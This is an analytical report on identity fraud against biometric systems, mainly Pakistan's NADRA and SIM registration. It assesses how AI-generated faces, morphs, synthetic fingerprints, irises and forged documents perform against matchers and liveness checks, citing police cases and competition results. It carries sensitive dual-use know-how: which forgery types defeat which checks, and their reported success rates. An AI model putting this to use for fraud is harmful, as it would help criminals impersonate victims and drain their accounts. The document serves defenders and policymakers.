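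PTA fined two other operators the same month, according to CW Pakistan's *PTA Imposes Rs 77.8 Million Fine on Jazz Over Illegal SIM Activations* (2026) and *PTA Fines Telenor Pakistan Rs 116.7 Million Over Illegal SIM Sales* (2026). The total is less certain. Biometric Update's *Pakistan fast-tracks digital identity as Digital Nation Act takes effect* put cumulative penalties at about 740 million rupees in July. In September, PTA's chairman told parliament that companies had paid or owed 4.5 billion rupees in all, according to Dunya News. The larger figure probably covers a longer period.

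PTA also reported blocking about 18.2 million SIMs in two and a half years. Dunya News described these as fraudulent SIMs in other people's names, but the official record of the hearing, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Standing Committee on Interior and Narcotics Control meets* (2026), gives no reason for the blocks. The number equals about 9 per cent of the country's 204 million active SIMs. If all the blocked SIMs were fraudulent, the fines would come to roughly 250 rupees per SIM, less than a US dollar, which would be a weak deterrent.

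Two members of parliament were among the victims. In January 2026 Farhan Chishti landed in Islamabad and found his phone dead because someone in Karachi had obtained a duplicate of his SIM. That person registered him for online banking and moved 1.5 million rupees out of his account, according to Geo News' *Dead phone, drained account* (2026). The shop owner told investigators that a customer had persuaded him to let the fingerprint device leave the counter, but nobody has explained how the fraudsters got Chishti's thumbprint. In a similar case, a Karachi businessman lost 8.5 million rupees. A bank officer had looked at the businessman's account shortly before the duplicate SIM appeared, and had opened about 30 accounts that later had withdrawals or restrictions. The officer admitted sharing customers' details. PTA fined the phone company 77.8 million rupees in each case, while the banks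 were only ordered to repay the victims.

### Where the fingerprints and records come from

Several leaks could have supplied the data for such frauds. Citing unnamed sources with knowledge of the report, Dawn's *2.7m citizens' data compromised over five years, probe finds* said a government investigation team had concluded that the details of 2.7 million citizens were compromised between 2019 and 2023. The team named NADRA offices in Karachi, Multan and Peshawar as allegedly involved. The details may have been names and numbers without biometrics. A senator said in January 2026 that NADRA had dismissed 15 officers over leaks, while an interior ministry official said modern protocols now protected "over 80 percent" of its data, Daily Times reported in *NADRA data is now more secure, senators told* (2026). The official did not explain which data this left out.

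Data also leaks from the organisations that use the register. In October 2026 police arrested a bank manager accused of selling thousands of people's NADRA records to fraudsters, according to Daily Pakistan's *Soneri Bank Manager lands behind bars for selling Pakistanis’ NADRA Data* (2026). PTA's chairman told parliament in September that criminals were getting fingerprints from airports, driving-licence centres and passport offices, according to Digital Pakistan. He also acknowledged that some phone company employees had leaked customers' data. In one case that officials described, someone took a woman's thumbprint on the pretext of giving her rations and used it to obtain a SIM that was later linked to terrorism. The thumbprint was genuine but taken under false pretences, as allegedly happened at fake health camps in Delhi.

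### The move to faces

At the end of 2025, Pakistan's federal government amended the National Identity Card Rules to recognise face photographs and iris scans as biometrics alongside fingerprints. NADRA said it had recommended the change because age and illness wear fingerprints away and many service points use poor scanners, according to APP. From 20 January 2026, people whose fingerprints could not be verified could go to a NADRA centre, where staff would photograph them and compare the picture with the one on record. If the faces match, NADRA issues a certificate that is valid for seven days and costs 20 rupees. The bank or phone shop then checks the certificate online with NADRA, which should expose a forgery.

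PTA was instead responding to fraudsters' use of copied fingerprints when it announced in April that buyers of new SIMs would need both a fingerprint and a face match, according to CW Pakistan's *PTA To Introduce Facial Verification Alongside Fingerprint For SIM Card Registration* (2026). By contrast, Zong's January agreement with NADRA makes face matching an alternative for people whose fingerprints are hard to read, The News reported. ProPakistani's *PTA Plans Facial Verification for SIM Issuance in Pakistan* (2026) also described PTA's July proposal as a way to help such users.

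These two designs have opposite effects on security. Suppose a forger had a 5 per cent chance of passing the fingerprint check and the same chance of passing the face check. If either is enough and the forger can try both, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent. If the system requires both, it is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. The figures are illustrative, and the second calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, which they would not if a dishonest retailer controlled both the camera and the scanner.

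It is unclear which verification system phone shops now use. On 3 September the National Assembly's committee was still calling for face and iris recognition, and the junior interior minister described the fingerprint system as "outdated". A day later Daily Pakistan's *Facial Verification Now Required for SIM Cards Under PTA’s New Fraud Measures* (2026) presented facial verification as already required. The committee also wanted customers to get an immediate alert when a company issues a SIM in their name. For a replacement SIM, the alert would have to go somewhere other than the number being replaced.

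### Has anyone used AI against NADRA?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI-generated face, fingerprint or document deceiving NADRA. The closest case is the arrest of three people in Pakistan in October 2026 over an alleged network that used AI to forge documents, but Pajhwok Afghan News' *3 arrested in Pakistan over alleged fraud targeting Canadian banks* (2026) reports that the targets were abroad.

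This is weak evidence that the system can resist such forgeries. Until 2026, banks, phone companies and government offices relied almost entirely on fingerprints, according to Dawn, so there would have been few face checks for an AI-made face to fool. Fraudsters also had large stocks of stolen prints, so they had little need for anything new. A successful forgery may have gone unnoticed.

Moving to faces makes a stolen fingerprint file useless where the face is the only biometric, and less useful where the system requires both. But a forger can find photographs of faces far more easily than fingerprints, as the Ahmedabad case suggested.

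Where the picture is taken matters just as much. At a NADRA centre, an official operates the camera and can see the person in front of it. But NADRA plans to offer the certificates at private franchises and, after it launches a national digital ID, to let people use face verification for all services through the Pak ID app. It already accepts face checks on the app for online passport applications and transfers of Islamabad-registered vehicles. The certificates show the photograph from NADRA's records beside the new one, so every bank or shop that files a copy also stores a picture similar to the one that future checks may use for comparison. Biometric Update noted in July that Pakistan still had no data protection law.

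### Qingdao and Hong Kong

The largest reported production of AI-made faces for this kind of fraud was in the Chinese city of Qingdao. In a case reported in March 2026, police there broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos, which fraudsters used to get past facial recognition and register fake accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China*. The network also traded personal data illegally.

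The figure of 50,000 is a count of videos, not of attempts to use them. The OECD's entry gives neither the number of successful registrations nor the amount of money lost, and the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated. Some videos may have failed, some customers may have bought several versions of one face, and some may never have used what they bought. The case is fairly good evidence that a market for such videos existed, since a network would be unlikely to keep making a product that never worked. It does not show what share of the videos worked or which companies' checks they defeated.

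Hong Kong police gave far more useful figures for an earlier, much smaller case. Six people allegedly used identity cards stolen from at least eight citizens to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications to 20 banks and other lenders. Lenders granted four of the applications, worth HK$200,000 (about US$26,000) in total, according to The Standard. When a bank or lender required facial recognition, the group used face-swapping software to look like someone else. Police said this succeeded once.

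The success rate of the face swap cannot be calculated from these figures, because police did not say how many times the group tried it. Dividing one by 90 would not give the rate, as some lenders may not have asked for a face check and others may have refused the loan for unrelated reasons. The figures do suggest that the group opened most of its 54 accounts without a successful face swap. It seems to have relied mostly on conventional document fraud. Police seized 13 forged identity cards, and the group used the stolen cards to register more than 30 prepaid SIMs.

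### Why vendors' percentages are not national rates

Companies that sell identity checks report growth in fraud that looks far more dramatic than these police cases. In a Biometric Update headline, one of them, Unico, warned that sophisticated AI-enabled attacks could rise 550 per cent in 2026. The figure is a forecast and does not measure past attacks. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) describes research by another vendor, Socure, which suggests that AI is widening the pool of fraudsters and that they target more businesses and exploit genuine identities. The use of genuine identities fits the Hong Kong and Pakistani cases.

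Even a vendor's count of past attacks measures several things at once:

attacks a vendor reports = attacks in the country × share aimed at its customers × share it detects

The number of attacks a vendor reports can rise because there are more attacks, because its market share grows, or because its software detects more of them. If a vendor doubled its market share and improved its software so that it caught 60 per cent of attacks instead of 30, it would report four times as many, a rise of 300 per cent, even if attacks in the country had not increased. Dividing by the number of checks the vendor carries out removes most of the effect of market share, but not that of better detection. The resulting rate may also be unrepresentative of the country, because the vendor's customers may be the companies that fraudsters target most, such as online lenders.

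A large percentage increase can also describe a small number of attacks. A 550 per cent rise turns 2 attacks per 100,000 checks into 13. Vendors also usually count attempts, and one small group can make dozens of them, as with the 90 loan applications in Hong Kong. Above all, detected attacks are the ones that failed, while banks and governments most need to know how many succeeded, which the vendor's software missed at the time.

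Official figures also have faults. In 2021 PTA's chairman claimed a 600 per cent fall in illegal SIM sales, which is impossible because sales cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. Biometric Update then reported the same figure as a rise. The claim was based on 175,000 illegal SIMs "last year" and 26,000 in October 2021. If both were monthly totals, sales fell by 85 per cent. If 175,000 was the total for a whole year, sales had almost doubled, since 26,000 a month is 312,000 a year.

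Police statistics also depend on how many cases police have time to investigate. The FIA's cybercrime wing had 162 investigators for 89,000 complaints in 2021, or about 550 each. Unlike any single vendor, the regulator, PTA, has data on the whole market. Its system already logs every SIM sale, so it could publish the share of each month's sales that later proved fraudulent. To show how much of that fraud involved AI, investigators would also have to record how each forger got through the check. India's crime statistics do not record this even for copied fingerprints.

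## What can AI-generated faces do against identity checks?

A face matcher will accept an AI-generated face if it looks enough like the picture on file. Forgers can make such a face by inventing a person, animating a photograph of a real person, swapping faces in live video, or blending two people's faces into one image. These methods are all called deepfakes, but they threaten different checks.

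### One word for several forgeries

Specialists disagree on what "deepfake" covers. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, use it for wholly invented faces. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, mostly reserves it for fakes of real people and classes invented faces as synthetic faces or morphs. According to Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a "Digital Taxonomy of Fraud" in September 2026 to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud.

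Persona analyzed 27 million selfies that had failed its liveness checks in early 2026 for reasons it linked to fraud. It sorted them by how the image reached the system and whether it contained AI content.

| | No AI content | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

AI content turned up in 23 per cent of the presentation attacks and 25 per cent of the injection attacks, so a rise in injection attacks would not by itself show that forgers were using more AI. When attackers injected video, they used footage of real people nearly three times as often as AI faces. Persona says many of these people were tricked into sharing a selfie, or took payment without fully understanding what it was for.

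Like other vendors' figures, these count attempts, including retries, and leave out the attacks that succeeded. They also include every failed selfie in the sample as fraud. If good AI faces get through more often than photographs of a screen, their share of successful fraud is higher than their share in the table.

### Why a matcher accepts each kind

A face matcher compares pictures without checking how they were made. It also has to tolerate changes in lighting, camera and age, because these vary between photos of the same genuine customer.

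An invented face can pass remote onboarding that compares a selfie only with a document, because the same face appears in both. The forger needs several consistent pictures of a person who does not exist. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, generative methods can now supply them, and the forger has to create each identity only once. The survey warns that such "ghosts" can fill customer databases with mule accounts, which criminals use to move money, and that deduplication can miss them because a forger can generate a new face for each account.

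Software can turn one photograph into a video in which the person blinks, speaks or turns. This threatens authentication because the face belongs to a real account holder. Raising the matcher's threshold does little to help, since a forgery made from the stored photograph could score higher than the real customer, who has aged since it was taken. Police in Ahmedabad allege this kind of forgery.

In a live face swap, software replaces the forger's face on screen while their head, body and room stay visible. The forger can hold a conversation and follow instructions, which threatens any check that relies on a live response. The new face can belong to a victim or to nobody, so the forger can either impersonate someone or invent an identity. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals combining face swaps with stolen or AI-generated documents and injection attacks.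 This doesn't show that the combination usually works, and police counted one successful swap in the Hong Kong case.

A morph is a single image that resembles two people. It threatens enrolment and the issuing of documents. Once an official document carries the morph, both people can use that document with their own faces. Liveness detection will correctly pass either of them, because a living person is in front of the camera.

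### Why blinking and head turns prove less than they did

Prompts to blink or turn were designed to stop forgeries that could not react, such as printed photographs and recordings. Most of the protection comes from unpredictability. If an app asks for three different actions out of six, in random order, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, so one recording of three actions has a 1 in 120 chance of matching. UIDAI's unpredictable prompts, which MicroSave described, rely on the same idea.

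A forger using real-time expression transfer or a live face swap doesn't need to guess what the app will ask, because they can follow its instructions as they appear. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes methods that transfer expressions from one face to another in real time, using only an ordinary colour camera. A correct response still shows that somebody is reacting at that moment, but it no longer shows that the face on the screen is theirs.

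Movement has also stopped giving forgeries away. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, 30 silent five-second clips per session and asked which were fake. Half of them were. Some of the fakes came from an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces, and others from video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Sorting the published results by type of forgery gives the following rates:

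| Type of fake | Judgements | Correctly called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier software that makes a face move or talk | 758 | 83% |
| Earlier face swaps | 394 | 59% |
| Newer systems that turn one real video frame into a video | 348 | 35% |

The volunteers judged only 25.2 per cent of clips from one of the newer systems to be fake, about the same as the 24 per cent of real clips they judged to be fake.

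This test used human viewers, and the clips did not have to respond to a prompt. The three newer systems took between 3 and 33 minutes to make each five-second clip on a high-end processor, which is far too slow for an app that allows a few seconds. In this evidence, the systems that produced the most convincing movement could not respond live. This may change. Lyu (2026), who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that quality had improved far beyond what many experts expected, and forecast that scammers would move from fixed videos to responsive avatars.

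Commercial services still prompt users to change their pose or distance from the camera. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) documented such prompts in a study of 15 providers of age checks for European adult websites, 10 of which can estimate age from a selfie.

Prompting users to move still has some value. Persona recommends random movements as one layer among several, which makes sense because two-thirds of the attempts it catches involve no AI and just show something to the camera.

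### Morphs and the photograph on file

A morph exploits the tolerance that lets a matcher recognise a customer ten years later. If *s* is the similarity score between two faces and *t* is the threshold for a match, a successful morph *M* of persons *A* and *B* meets these conditions:

*s*(*M*, *A*) ≥ *t* and *s*(*M*, *B*) ≥ *t*, although *s*(*A*, *B*) < *t*

Face-matching software that can tell two people apart can still match both of them to a blend of their faces. If one of them applies for a passport with the blended photograph, the government issues a genuine document that both can use. The security features and any digital signature are real, but the signature shows only that the issuer approved the photograph. Blending works best for people of the same sex and of similar age and race, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance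 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A blend of two lookalikes is hard for an official to notice, and a blend of siblings is even harder.

Nobody knows how common morphs are. The guidance says the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration work. It also cites a 2018 report of activists who got a photomontage into a passport.

Better face recognition has not solved the problem of morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing public test, measures how often a morph matches both people in it when the threshold is set for a false match rate of one in 10,000. Mei Ngan, who works on the test, showed a 2026 workshop that leading companies' matchers now miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but that their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing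 in on operational morph detection*. This is probably because a matcher that tolerates more ageing and poorer photographs also accepts a picture that is half someone else more readily. NIST hopes that the problem may fade if developers' matchers learn to tell twins apart.

Dedicated detection software comes in two kinds. Single-image detectors check the submitted photograph for traces of blending. They do well on morphs made with the same software as their training examples, but Ngan and Grother found that accuracy is often very poor on unfamiliar types. Differential detectors compare the submitted photograph with a trusted one, such as one taken at a border gate. They perform more consistently because they compare identity instead of relying on the marks a particular program leaves.

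In Ngan's example, a leading differential detector caught about 72 per cent of morphs and wrongly flagged one genuine photograph in a hundred. If 100 of 100,000 passport photographs were morphs, the detector would find about 72 of them and also flag about 999 genuine photographs, or about 14 for every morph it caught. An agency with few investigators could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more morphs. NIST's summary table uses a false detection rate of only three in a thousand. Ngan and Grother wrote in 2025 that some detectors were already accurate enough to be useful in operation. Ngan was later more cautious and suggested running them behind the scenes and checking afterwards whether the flagged cases were morphs.

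Searching the whole register can also help detect morphs. When someone renews a document with a morph, the search may return earlier photographs of two people, each with a high but slightly reduced score. A genuine renewal should return one person with a very high score. National systems that already run deduplication could reuse it for this check, provided both people are on file.

The most effective remedy is to control how the photograph is taken. Ngan and Grother recommend that a trained attendant take it in person, or that vetted photographers at places such as post offices send it directly to the issuing agency. An applicant who never handles the file cannot replace it. Photo booths and secure phone apps are weaker substitutes. Both need protection against presentation attacks, and apps are also at risk of injection attacks. In Aadhaar's usual enrolment, an operator takes the picture,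 so an applicant is unlikely to be able to submit a morph unless the operator is corrupt. NADRA's Pak ID app is more exposed because applicants take their own photographs unsupervised, although the fingerprints it collects offer a second check. Supervision does not remove morphs already on file, which remain usable until the document expires or somebody notices them.

### How well people spot generated faces

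Guo and colleagues tested 524 adults on still portraits from five image generators. Before any training, people who judged single images were right about 57 per cent of the time when the fakes came from a 2020 system and about 89 per cent when they came from a 2024 one. They were right 75 to 82 per cent of the time with a widely used chatbot's 2025 image generator. The newer pictures tended to look too polished, which people noticed without help, while the older system's faults were small and local.

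These results don't show that generated faces are becoming easier to spot. The researchers used the generators' direct output without retouching, and a forger can discard every picture that looks too perfect. *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that generated faces can look more authentic than photographs of real people, especially to older adults. Both findings can be true because detection depends heavily on which generator made the face.

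Training can help people spot AI-generated faces. A short video and some practice questions about one generator's faults raised accuracy on single images from 58 to 68 per cent for the 2020 system's images and from 82 to 94 per cent for the chatbot's images. Guo and colleagues found no significant decline five months later. General training gave smaller gains overall, and it reduced accuracy on single images from the 2024 system from 88 to 81 per cent. An examiner at a bank doesn't know which generator a forger has used, so the results for general training are the more realistic guide.

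Results for video vary just as widely. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly identified 72 per cent of fake videos and 79 per cent of real ones, and were equally confident about both. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, people correctly identified 76 per cent of real clips but only 52.6 per cent of fakes from the seven newest generators. The clips were silent and five seconds long, which may have made the task harder.

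### What this means for video calls with a bank officer

Some banks have an officer verify new customers by video call. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that vendors are adding fraud detection to live conversations. An officer has advantages over the people in these experiments, including sound, more time and the chance to ask questions, but has usually never met the customer and has many calls to get through.

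The experiment closest to the officer's task is in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), where 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named. They judged 81 per cent of all videos correctly but accepted 27 per cent of the fakes. The sample was small and watched recordings, and none of these studies tested bank officers on live calls.

The rarity of fraud makes the officer's job harder still. Suppose one caller in 1,000 is using a generated face and an officer performs like Shykula's volunteers. The officer would have about a 53 per cent chance of catching the forger and would wrongly suspect about 240 of the 999 genuine customers. No bank could run a service that way. Officers would probably learn to accept nearly everyone, and would then miss more forgeries than the volunteers did.

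A realistic face is therefore a poor basis for approving an account. Lyu expects the main defence to shift from human judgement to signed media and forensic software. An officer can still ask about details in official records, as NADRA does for people whose fingerprints no longer scan, although leaked records weaken that check. The officer can also refuse to finish remotely and send the customer to a branch. Ngan and Grother suggest the same step when software flags a remote enrolment, which assumes applicants can reach a staffed office.

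## Can AI-generated fingerprints pass as real ones?

Generative models can produce fingerprint images that matching software treats as real. These help a forger much less than generated faces do, because a model cannot work out the ridges of a finger it has no image of. An invented print can therefore match a particular account holder only by chance. Researchers have found ways to raise the chance of a match, mainly against small sensors.

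### What a fingerprint matcher compares

The ridges on a fingertip form arches, loops or whorls. Millions of people share each of these patterns, so most matchers rely on minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Software records the position (*x*, *y*) of each one and the direction *θ* of the ridge there, then scores how well the minutiae in two prints agree. Some matchers also compare other features, such as the spacing of the ridges.

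Small sensors, like those on many phones, read only part of a finger. A partial print has less to compare, so two strangers' prints are more likely to agree by chance. People also never put a finger down in exactly the same place twice, so these systems store several partial images of each finger and accept a match with any of them. If a phone stores *k* images of each of *n* fingers, a stranger's single touch gets *n* × *k* chances, and the formula for searching a whole register becomes:

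chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿᵏ

If a system stores 12 images of one finger and has a false match rate (*f*) of 0.1 per cent, the chance of a false match with at least one image is about 1.2 per cent. Storing a second finger the same way doubles the chance to about 2.4 per cent.

### One image that matches many people

Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, tried to exploit this weakness by creating a single artificial print that would match as many strangers as possible. They trained an image generator on real fingerprints, then searched its output for the image that a commercial matcher accepted for the most people. Their main dataset contained 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, captured with a small electronic sensor. They used half of these people for the search and the other half for the test.

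The table shows the share of the 360 test subjects whom the images matched. The second column is calculated from the formula above, assuming that the false match rate applies to each stored image and that errors are independent.

| False match rate | Expected for an ordinary stranger's print | Matcher used in the search | Two other matchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0% and 0.8% |
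| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% and 3.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 31.4% and 25.3% |

The researchers doubted that any real system would use the 1 per cent setting and considered 0.1 per cent more realistic. At that setting, one image matched 81 of the 360 people. At the strictest setting, it matched four.

The images worked much less well on matchers not used in the search. Bontrager and colleagues put the advantage over an average fingerprint at around 30 times on one of these matchers, but their baseline is the false match rate for a single comparison. If an ordinary print also gets 12 chances, the advantage at the two looser settings falls to between two and three times. Results also varied a lot between matchers. At the 0.1 per cent setting, an image from a second generator, trained on inked thumbprints, matched 23 per cent of people on one of these matchers and under 1 per cent on the other.

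The researchers fed image files directly to matching software and did not make an artificial finger or test one on a sensor. They also tried to match anyone in a group, which would help a thief with many stolen phones more than someone trying to get into a particular person's bank account. A fraudster with a long list of leaked Aadhaar numbers could try the same print against each one, but a scanner that reads most of a fingertip gives the matcher much more to compare. The authorities could also look for near-identical prints submitted under many different numbers.

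### What later generators are for

Most later research has instead aimed to produce artificial fingerprints for training matchers. Developers need large numbers of fingerprints, including several impressions of each finger, but real ones are expensive to collect and sensitive to share. Abbas, Purnapatra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation* that privacy rules have led to the removal of several well-known collections from public access. *FPGAN-Control* (2024) reported that matchers trained only on invented fingers were as accurate as those trained on real ones, and sometimes more so. Grosz and Jain (2024), in *Universal Fingerprint Generation*, reached a similar result with a generator that can show the same invented finger as different scanners would record it.

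Liveness detectors must be trained on both real and fake fingers, and the fakes are slow and costly to make. Abbas and colleagues trained models on 20,844 prints from 338 people, then generated scanner images of live fingers and of eight kinds of fake finger. In matching tests, they found no significant sign that the generated prints reproduced those of people in the training data. This protects the volunteers and suggests that a forger could not use such a model to recover their prints.

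Artificial fingerprints can also help forensic software. *AFID* (2026), a system for identifying marks that fingers leave on surfaces, was trained partly on about 84,000 artificial marks. Its developers made these from existing prints, so they knew which finger each mark represented.

A forger might instead use a generator to improve a poor copy of a real print. Hussein, Jain and Nandakumar (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Intra-finger Variability of Diffusion-based Latent Fingerprint Generation*, although they were studying training data for forensic work. They used Grosz and Jain's generator to turn clean prints into realistic surface marks, then checked whether a matcher still recognised the finger. At a false match rate of about 0.01 per cent, it recognised 89 to 99 per cent of the marks generated from real prints, depending on the surface and how the mark was recovered, compared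 with 75 to 97 per cent of genuine marks.

The generator mostly preserved the finger's identity, but it added and removed a few minutiae, especially where the source image was poor. When the requested style did not suit the source, it generated whole areas of ridges that were not in the source. A model can fill a gap in a smudged print with plausible ridges, but they will not be the owner's. AI may therefore be least useful for repairing the poorest copies.

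### From an image to a false finger

To use any of these images at a shop counter or a cash agent's terminal, a forger has to turn it into an object that the scanner will read. Liveness detection checks that object in the same way whether its ridge pattern was copied or generated, but a copied print is far more likely to match the victim's record. Generative AI therefore adds little at present to the fingerprint fraud on public record in India and Pakistan, where the thieves mostly had copies of real prints already.

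Generated prints could be more useful for enrolling people who do not exist, but deduplication might flag them. Bontrager and colleagues found that their ordinary generated images, before any search for a master print, produced false matches about twice as often as real prints. If newer generators share this fault, an invented applicant would be more likely than an honest one to trigger a manual review.

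An injection attack would need no physical object, but a stolen image file would serve better than an invented one there too.

### What the fingerprint liveness competitions found

The best public evidence on whether software can recognise false fingers comes from LivDet, a competition that university researchers have run since 2009. Its early results probably overstated how well the software worked. According to the *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022), the organisers used essentially the same materials for the false fingers in the first three editions, so developers may have tuned their software to recognise those materials. The organisers added unfamiliar materials to the test in 2015, and since 2017 they have used different ones for training and testing.

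In the 2023 edition, five teams entered 17 algorithms. The organisers supplied genuine and false examples from two named scanners, but only genuine examples from two unidentified scanners. *LivDet2023* (2023) reports an average APCER, the share of attacks wrongly accepted, of 14.91 per cent on the named scanners and 39.58 per cent on the unidentified ones. The gap reflects differences in the artificial fingers as well as the scanners. Tests on the unidentified scanners used only a newer type of artificial finger, made without the owner's full cooperation, while tests on the named scanners also included older types.

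The latest edition was harder still, because the organisers provided no training data and left teams to find their own. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reported results for only three entrants on conventional scanners: the companies Dermalog and JIIOV and the Brazilian university UNIFESP. The organisers also tested each detector together with a matcher, using fake copies of the right person's finger.

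| Entrant | False fingers accepted by liveness detection (APCER) | Genuine fingers rejected by liveness detection (BPCER) | False fingers accepted by the combined system | Genuine users rejected by the combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| JIIOV | 27.3% | 1.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Dermalog | 96.2% | 1.0% | 50.7% | 18.8% |

UNIFESP's combined system stopped almost every attack only because it turned away almost everyone. JIIOV had the best balance, but it still accepted about one false finger in six and rejected nearly one genuine attempt in five. Dermalog's 96 per cent probably reflects how the company calibrated its first entry, because in a separate task on the same scanners its detector missed only 1 to 3 per cent of copies made with the owner's cooperation. Orrù and colleagues concluded that a badly chosen threshold can by itself make an otherwise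 accurate system unusable.

How the false finger was made mattered as much as which software checked it. JIIOV's detector wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of the copies made with the owner's cooperation, but 46 to 49 per cent of the newer type, which is made from traces that people leave behind. The newer type is closer to real fraud, since few victims help to copy their own fingers. All the copies were of real fingers, so LivDet tested how well software detects an artificial object, not how well it detects AI-generated ridge patterns. With only three entrants, the results are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, and they provide no direct evidence about the software that UIDAI or Pakistan's phone companies use.

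Machine learning did help the attacker in another way. Without access to the entrants' models, the organisers made small digital changes to images of false fingers, calculated to mislead liveness software. JIIOV's error rate rose for four of the seven kinds of attack tested and reached nearly 79 per cent for one. UNIFESP's stayed below 7 per cent, and Dermalog's software could not process many of the altered images, so in practice it rejected them. Because the organisers altered the images after capture, a forger using this method would need an injection attack or a way to reproduce the changes on a physical object.

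A public app that reads fingerprints with a phone camera has to work on many phone models, and its liveness check may fail on models missing from its training data. NADRA's Pak ID app already reads fingerprints this way, and in 2023 UIDAI began working with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay on a touchless system with its own liveness check, Biometric Update reported. LivDet's 2025 contactless test had one entry, from Dermalog. In the liveness-only task it was at least 95 per cent accurate on three phone models, but accuracy fell to 56 per cent on a fourth, which was missing from its training data. Almost all the errors on that phone were genuine fingers that the software rejected, about 93 per cent of them.

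### Artificial irises

Iris matchers compare the fine texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. A generated iris is limited in the same way as a generated fingerprint because it belongs to nobody, but it is hard for both people and software to recognise as false.

In *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023), 300 people each labelled 50 eye images as real or false. They accepted 30 per cent of printed eyes and about half of the better generated irises as real, and rejected 38 per cent of genuine irises. Because they were not much better than chance, an enrolment operator should not rely on looking at the image.

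Software detected physical fakes far better than generated images. The organisers trained four of their own detectors without images from the newer generators, and each missed more than 97 per cent of the best generated irises. When they added examples from those generators to the training data, the miss rate fell below 3 per cent. The lower figure is optimistic because a developer cannot count on having examples from the generator a forger will use. Tinsley and colleagues noted that forgers are more likely to inject generated irises than to show them to a camera. For a presentation attack, a printed copy of a real eye is the more relevant threat, and it also carries the victim's own pattern.

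In *When Humans Judge Irises*, Mitcheff and Czajka (2026) showed 163 people pairs of iris images and asked whether both came from the same eye. Participants recognised 75 per cent of genuine same-eye pairs but only 57.55 per cent of generated ones, although matching software had scored the generated pairs as the same eye. Generated images of one eye therefore seem to vary in ways that people notice but that don't prevent a software match.

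Generated irises, like generated fingerprints, can help defenders. *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2024) describes a working liveness detector trained only on artificial images, although it was less accurate than detectors trained in the usual way. In the 2025 iris competition, Dermalog's software was 99.99 per cent accurate at detecting patterned contact lenses, which hide the wearer's own iris, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025). The organisers found that it was still difficult to spot irises that AI had blended, and to catch printouts and other simple fakes under the conditions of a real payment service.

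## Can AI-generated documents pass remote checks?

An image generator can now produce a picture of an identity card that looks right to most people. Banks and phone companies often rely on software to judge whether a card is genuine, and public tests have found very large differences in how well these products detect forgeries. Most of those tests used physical forgeries, or genuine cards with a few details altered, so they are only indirect evidence about fully AI-generated cards.

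### What a document check examines

In remote onboarding, software checks the applicant's photograph of a card or passport for signs of forgery. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) surveys the research on these signs.

Layout is the simplest feature to check because an issuer prints every card of one type to the same template, with each field in a set place and font. Printed security features, such as fine background patterns, tiny text and holograms, are harder to copy, but a phone cannot record some features that an official can check by hand, such as raised print and ink that glows under ultraviolet light. Software also inspects the portrait for signs of replacement, such as a visible edge or lighting that doesn't match the rest of the card.

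The data on a document should also be consistent. The birth date must come before the issue date, and the machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport must match the main details printed above them. A careful forger can make every field agree, so checking consistency mostly catches mistakes.

Other signs suggest that the applicant photographed a copy. A screen can leave wavy interference patterns in the picture, and a printout can leave a pattern of ink dots. Both patterns may be absent in an injection attack.

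Some checks do not depend on a document's appearance. Many passports contain a chip that an electronic reader can authenticate, but Das and colleagues note that many remote services cannot use the chip and that a forger may be able to relay responses from a genuine chip elsewhere. A service can also check a digitally signed code, such as Aadhaar's QR code, or query the issuer's register.

### Cards from public image generators

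In 2025 a public demonstration in Bengaluru used a generative model to produce realistic imitations of an Aadhaar card and a PAN card, which carries an Indian taxpayer's number. Das and colleagues cite it as evidence that visual inspection is no longer enough. There appears to be no public record of either card passing a real check. The demonstration showed that the pictures could fool a person glancing at them, but not that they could fool a bank's software. Checking the details with the issuer would have exposed the forgeries unless those details belonged to a real person.

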